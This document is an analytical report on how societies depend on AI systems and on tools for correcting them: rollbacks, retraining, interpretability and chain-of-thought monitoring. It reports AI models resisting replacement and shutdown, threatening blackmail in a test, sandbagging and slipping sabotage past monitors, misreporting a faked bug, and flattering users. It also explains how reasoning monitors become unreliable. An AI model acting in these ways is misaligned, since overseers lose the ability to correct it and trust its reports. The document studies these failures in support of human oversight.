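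The sudden rush to Opus 4.8 may have slowed it down or changed its usage limits, which complicates the comparison. But the result agrees with the waterworks example, in which the town lost very little by switching to a system three months behind the best. The result doesn't show what happens when people lose AI altogether, and nobody could have come to depend on Fable 5 in particular within three days.

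### Losing a favourite, and losing a supplier

Users had much longer to get attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without warning. Many people protested. Some complained about disrupted work, others missed the model's warm manner, and a few regarded it as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

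In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February despite further protests, so users' objections had delayed the retirement by six months. The replacement could do nearly everything that GPT-4o did, so the episode is weak evidence about dependence on AI for work. It is better evidence that some people will resist losing an AI system for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Such resistance could weaken a society's will to give one up.

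Programmers who use Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, got more notice. On 28 August 2026, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of use, because other Musk companies had broken them. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), the 76 days were the longest notice the contract allowed, but Cursor would get none of OpenAI's new models during that time.

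*OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (Business Today, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor users' traffic, although Cursor had been OpenAI's customer for nearly four years. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gave users three choices, none of which was to write code without AI: pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account, which would not work with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents; install OpenAI's own coding extension; or use another company's model. Cursor had offered a choice of models from the start, so the cut-off threatened it far less than it would have an editor built on OpenAI's models alone.

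### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic was the first AI company allowed on the Pentagon's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The two fell out because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase out those already in use. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

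The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI made a deal with it within hours, and Musk's company xAI was reportedly cleared for classified work soon afterwards. Removing Claude took much longer. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military kept using Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran after breaking with Anthropic. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but on 25 September the Associated Press still reported that the Pentagon could "continue" removing Claude.

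Civilian agencies moved faster. FedScoop's *Anthropic says Trump ban puts federal contractor partnerships ‘in jeopardy’* reports that over the next several days they cancelled or paused their use of Claude, which had been answering questions in chatbots and automating routine office work. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* reports that the health department, national laboratories and a NASA research centre had tried it or built it into their systems. An agency could presumably drop a pilot project more easily than the military could replace a system during a war. The reports focus on contracts and suppliers, so it is unclear from them whether any office went back to doing the work by hand.

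On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the order to all agencies and the wider measures against Anthropic, calling them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one, under a different law, that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. That ruling did not bar the rest of the government from using Claude, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

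Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals judges thought the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do things the military considered necessary and within the contract. A supplier can control what a system does in practice even when the customer has every legal right to use it as it likes. The Pentagon was able to switch suppliers because it had the authority to leave, rivals to turn to and six months to make the change, but its new suppliers also control what their models will do.

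### How much an easy recovery proves

Most of these users switched to another AI system or waited for the old one to come back. The Italians came closest to doing without AI, but they had depended on ChatGPT for four months at most. Their quick recovery is what one would expect of people whose skills were still fresh. It does not show what would happen after thirty years, when the people who remembered the old methods had retired. A slow recovery would have been more informative, because programmers who could not work for weeks after only four months with a chatbot would have been an early warning of much worse to come. The closest examples in these cases are the novices who had not fully recovered and the student who could not program alone.

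Hospitals' dependence on computers offers a comparison, since it is older and deeper than their dependence on AI. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, cancelled many appointments and kept emergency care going, and the service needed about four months to restore its systems fully. Paper was slower and riskier, but it was enough for the most urgent work, and staff already knew how to use it. Many hospitals rehearse such failures. A hospital that used AI to make diagnoses would need doctors who could make them too, and maintaining that skill is harder than keeping paper forms in stock.

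A better test would remove all AI help, not just one company's, from people who had relied on it for years, and last long enough to show whether they recovered. Suppose a government has forty offices that decide benefit claims. Each office decided 75 claims a day before it had AI and decides 100 with it. The government picks twenty offices at random and switches off their AI for eight weeks. The results in the table are made up.

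| Claims a day in week 1 | Claims a day in week 8 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | The staff have lost only the tool |
| 55 | 75 | They were out of practice and have recovered |
| 55 | 57 | They have lost the skill, or never had it |

Without the figure from before AI, the first result would look like a 25 percent loss of ability. The government would also have to check a sample of decisions for mistakes, because staff can keep up their speed by lowering their standards, as some of the Korean diarists did. And it would have to report newer staff's results separately. An office might reach 75 claims a day only because three older employees were doing nearly all the work.

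Even a full recovery might not be enough if the workload has grown, as it did in the town that doubled in size. If people now submit 100 claims a day because the AI made applying easy, an office that can decide only 75 falls behind by 25 a day, or 1,000 claims over eight five-day weeks.

The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which took AI away from 13 doctors, and the Korean diary study are small versions of this test. Both involved people who had used AI for a few years at most. A public agency could start by withdrawing AI for a few days from work where delays do little harm, to see how well its current staff cope. Repeating the trial every year with the same measurements would show whether staff took longer to recover each year.

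## Copying, inspecting, retraining and rolling back AI systems

An office that found its AI deciding claims badly would probably ask the supplier to fix it rather than go back to deciding them by hand. The supplier might be able to restore last year's version, inspect the AI's reasoning, retrain it overnight, or test it by offering a thousand copies the same bribe and counting how many took it. A ruler with a bad minister could do none of this, though he could argue with the minister, threaten him or dismiss him.

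Engineers can copy, inspect, retrain and roll back an AI system, at least roughly, which is the best reason to think that depending on AI might be safer than depending on a person. When Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck, Germany lost his knowledge of its treaties. If engineers can remove a fault from an AI system and keep the rest of its abilities, people will seldom have to choose between tolerating the fault and losing the system's work. A stored copy could also teach a trade to later generations after its last human practitioners had died.

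### Going back to an earlier version

A model's weights are numbers that a developer can store in a file. After further training, the developer can save the new weights in a separate file and keep the old one. Engineers can then roll back without new research or training by loading the old file and sending users' requests to that version of the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback of GPT-4o. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT users, and by Friday all of them had it. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

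OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

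Rolling back the GPT-4o update took a day once OpenAI had decided to do it, but noticing that the model had become too flattering took two days, even though anyone can recognise flattery. If the update had instead made GPT-4o slightly worse at warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines, the problem might not have shown up at all in a weekend of users' reactions.

Developers can only restore versions that they have kept. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as more than he had seen from any other AI company, but wrote that practical access to old models remained unsolved. Storing a file is cheap, but the cost of offering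 old models to the public grows roughly in line with their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still lets paying users talk to it, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) does not promise the same access to other models.

Anthropic also had a safety reason for its promise. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when researchers left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. These results are relevant to rollbacks, which also replace one model with another. Engineers today control the files and computers and don't need a model's consent, but they would have more to worry about if a much more capable system were running those computers.

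Developers can also permanently switch off a model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated a model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never released this model, so the public could not have come to depend on it.

### What an older version leaves undone

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 167 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, so a company that went back from Astra to GPT-5 would undo about 13 months of progress. Its model would score 17 points lower, but still 24 points higher than GPT-4. Companies managed with GPT-5 a year ago and could probably do so again if they had built nothing since then that depended on Astra.

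In the town with the AI-run waterworks, that could change quickly. The system does work worth 59.7 in year 6. Suppose engineers discover that it acquired a serious fault in year 5. If they restore the year-4 version, whose work is worth 41.5, the town loses 18.2 a year. If the town puts a new trainee in charge, whose work is worth 4, it loses 55.7. Rolling back is the better choice if the old version is good enough. A town that needs work worth 16 could return to the original system, whose work was worth 20. But if the town has grown until it needs 45, only the year-5 and year-6 versions can do enough, and both have the fault.

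The old version may also no longer work with the systems around it. By year 6 the town's pumps, billing software and chemical suppliers may all exchange messages in a format that didn't exist in year 4. Engineers can write software to translate between the old and new formats, but this would take time, and the water might be unsafe in the meantime.

Rolling back the AI system does not improve the trainee's work either. His work is worth 4 both before and after the rollback, and it will stay at 4 if the restored system also does every task he could have practised on.

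### Retraining

A rollback removes everything the developer has added since the old version, including improvements, while retraining is meant to remove only the fault. To retrain a model, developers typically show it examples of good answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more likely. They then have it attempt many tasks and adjust the weights again to favour whatever scores well.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI do the retraining. They chose ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful. Five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and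 tried again.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model resisted flattery in 60 percent of cases before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero for that fault. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

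For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their results on that test also reduced the fault in almost all simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the automated researchers could practise against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

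Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who worked on seven of the faults for up to eight hours each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour and the people cost $150, so a developer can afford many more attempts with AI.

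In the experiment most relevant to dependence, a weaker model retrained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. The early version had received only the first part of its safety training. After more than 50 attempts, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on simulated audits to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

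Two points is about six weeks of progress at the pace from GPT-5 to Astra, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a much weaker overseer could retrain a superintelligent AI. The audits also covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. In the main experiments, most of the target models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

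A developer may also find that a new version has a problem that seemed smaller in an earlier one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it reported that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its task. If a later version did worse at this in tests, OpenAI could easily hold it back and keep Astra in use, but withdrawing the later version after a year of public use would be much harder.

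AI models have sometimes kept or hidden behaviour that their developers tried to train out of them. A better score after retraining is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the fault is gone.

### Who would judge the result

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people chose the tests and the automated researchers tried to pass them. This works only for faults that people have already noticed and know how to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it needed one. By 2026 researchers had published several, which the automated researchers could use.

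In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong if AI did most of this work. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe and estimate how likely it is to be hiding its real aims. The final assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research were trying to deceive anyone.

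Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that few people would think to look for. For instance, an AI that tests another model for hidden aims might give a file a name that reveals the test to that model. AI may also offer arguments that no human can follow. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until experiments corrected them, but a mistaken assessment of an AI's safety may not be discovered until the AI causes harm.

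Separate pieces of evidence may also share a weakness, just as rival AI systems often make the same mistakes. If three safety tests each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten, a company that assumes they fail independently would expect all three to miss it one time in a thousand. But if copies of the same AI designed the tests, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AI systems to do research on problems whose answers people can check, and hope that the systems behave as well on problems people can't check. Or they could break hard judgements into parts small enough for people to check. Neither method is reliable yet. Until one is, people who let AI do the retraining would also depend on AI to tell them whether it had worked.

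### Reading a model's internal activity

People could judge better if they could look inside a model instead of relying on its answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for reading some of what a model is processing but has not written down.

A language model passes text through many layers of calculation, and at each layer its activity is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how small changes in *h* affect the model's final layer, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. They can then compute

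scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*),

where norm rescales the numbers and *W* is the part of the model that turns its final layer into a score for every word it could write. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would generally make the model more likely to write, either next or later on. The result is a short list of words that anyone can read.

The researchers changed these patterns to test whether they affect the model's answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider", but the word appears in the list partway through. After the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

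Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one safety test that used a fictional scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never tried to blackmail him. But the words "fake" and "fictional" had appeared in its internal activity before it wrote anything, and when researchers suppressed such patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour apparently depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have learned from its answers.

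The same method can help developers check whether retraining has changed a model as they intended. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what to write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to do the task itself. They then gave it records of jobs in which an agent had faked a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words about ethics and reflection that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22, which suggests that most of the improvement on that test came from those patterns.

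Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on an open model from another company. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he expects the method to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

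Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the method can catch every dangerous plan. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of a model's internal activity, and well-practised behaviour can bypass them. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A harmful behaviour that training had made equally automatic might leave no trace in the list of words the method produces. The method also looks for single words, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

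That limit would matter more with a superintelligent AI, which might use concepts that people have no words for. Researchers have found such concepts in AlphaZero by other means, but chess is a narrow domain.

### Written reasoning that people can no longer trust

Developers can follow a model's reasoning more easily when it writes out steps before answering. They can read this chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating or sabotage. A minister's private notes would have been similarly useful to a ruler, as long as the minister didn't know that anyone was reading them.

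OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable. Astra can control its written reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's fuller safety report calls this a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. A 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers and others had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

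Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, and the company found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model that had become better at hiding misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags, so the drop is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be for a model whose reasoning was easier to monitor.

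Future designs could make written reasoning even less informative. Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers several times so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A company that adopted such a standard alone might have to give up some performance that its rivals kept.

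### Copies as archives and teachers

Copying is the control most relevant to lost human skills. When the last engineer who understands a process dies, her tacit knowledge is lost, but people can make an exact copy of an AI system that has learned the process, and the copy doesn't lose its skills from lack of practice. If the town's water engineers all retired, a stored system might still be able to explain how to run the plant, set exercises and correct a beginner's mistakes.

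A good archive of AI systems would partly answer the claim that lost skills could never come back. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks until people who still made them happened to arrive, but a society with such an archive would not have to rely on that kind of luck. Park and colleagues' model of skill loss assumes that the means of starting again from nothing never decay. That assumption is more plausible for a file than for a college, as long as someone looks after the file and keeps computers that can run it.

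However, a stored system can only teach what it has learned. A model trained on written records may lack the parts of a craft that practitioners didn't write down, like the feel of smooth dough. It could also have learned a process without learning why the process works, just as Fogbank's first makers apparently didn't know that their material needed an impurity. Copies of the model would have the same gaps.

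Students would also need a way to check what the AI taught them. Someone who builds a kayak from an AI's instructions will soon find out whether it floats, but someone learning to manage a national bank may not find out for ten years whether the lessons were sound. And if people were giving up an AI system because they no longer trusted it, they could hardly rely on a copy of it to teach them how to manage without it. An older version from before the trouble began would be a better choice, and it might also be easier to learn from if its methods were closer to ones people can carry out themselves.

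Experiments suggest that how much people learn from an AI depends heavily on how they use it. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions got better at similar puzzles, while students who could ask a chatbot for answers learned less mathematics. An archive of AI teachers would not help people who could let the same AI do the work and saw no reason to learn it themselves.

### One fault in every copy

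Copying spreads faults as well as knowledge. Suppose a thousand clinics each have a doctor with a 2 percent chance of not having learned to recognise a certain rare disease. On average, 20 clinics will miss it, and if the doctors trained independently, the number will almost never exceed 40. A patient who gets the wrong answer can try the clinic in the next town. If all the clinics use copies of one AI system with the same 2 percent chance of a blind spot, the average is still 20, but there is a 98 percent chance that no clinic misses the disease and a 2 percent chance that every clinic does.

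The same uniformity makes faults easier to correct once someone has found them. A health ministry would have to find and retrain about 20 doctors, while the AI's developer could send out one new file. OpenAI took about two days to roll out the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and about one day to restore the old version.

When clinics use identical copies of an AI, it is very important to notice a fault in time. When doctors disagree, a patient or colleague may start asking questions, but identical copies give the same answer, which can look like confirmation. Clinics would learn more from keeping a few doctors who work without the AI than from comparing copies, even if those doctors made more mistakes on average.

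A developer can also correct only the copies it controls. Unlike a minister, a model's weights can be in thousands of places at once, including some the developer doesn't know about. OpenAI says it encrypts the stored versions of models like Astra. If someone stole a dangerous model's weights, or its developer had already published them, a rollback would not change those copies.

### Correcting an AI and ceasing to need it

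People can correct what an AI does and still depend on it. They stop depending on it when they can do the work themselves or accept going without it. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o in a day, for example, but the correction did not make users any less dependent on ChatGPT.

Copying, inspecting, retraining and rolling back are mainly ways to correct AI systems. None of them reduces the quality of work that people need or improves the quality they can achieve themselves. Copying is the most useful to people who want to stop depending on AI, because they can learn from the copy. Rollback can also help, because an older system can do the work while they learn. But developers use these tools almost entirely to improve their products, and nobody has yet used them to help a whole profession take its work back from AI.

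The developer usually also controls the tools for inspecting, retraining and rolling back an AI. ChatGPT's users could complain about the flattery, but only OpenAI could restore the old model. A town that ran an open model on its own computers could roll it back without asking anyone, but it would need its own experts or help from another AI to inspect or retrain it. People are therefore less protected when only someone else can correct the AI they depend on than when they can correct it themselves.

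To have an AI system corrected, people must first recognise bad work, and then judge whether the corrected system is any better. If they could do both reliably, and could always have faults put right, depending on the system permanently might be no worse than depending on wheat. But a town whose last water engineer has retired may be unable to do either. The loss of skill that makes it hard for people to stop using an AI also makes it hard for them to supervise it, so they could lose the ability to leave and the ability to correct it at the same time.

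A town could still use these tools to keep the option of leaving. Suppose it needs work worth 8 a year and decides in year 0 to freeze its AI system, which can do work worth 20, by accepting no more updates. The trainee practises on part of the work while the frozen system does the rest and checks his results. When he took over alone, the town fell short by a total of 10 before his work reached 8 in year 4. With the frozen system making up the difference, the town need not fall short, and it can switch the system off in year 4. The plan would fail for a town that needed 16, because the trainee's work never exceeds 10.

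Even the smaller town might give up the frozen system before its engineer had finished learning. The latest version would be worth 4 more than the frozen one in year 1 and 21.5 more in year 4. The council would have to turn down that gain every year, and any member could propose taking the update at any meeting.
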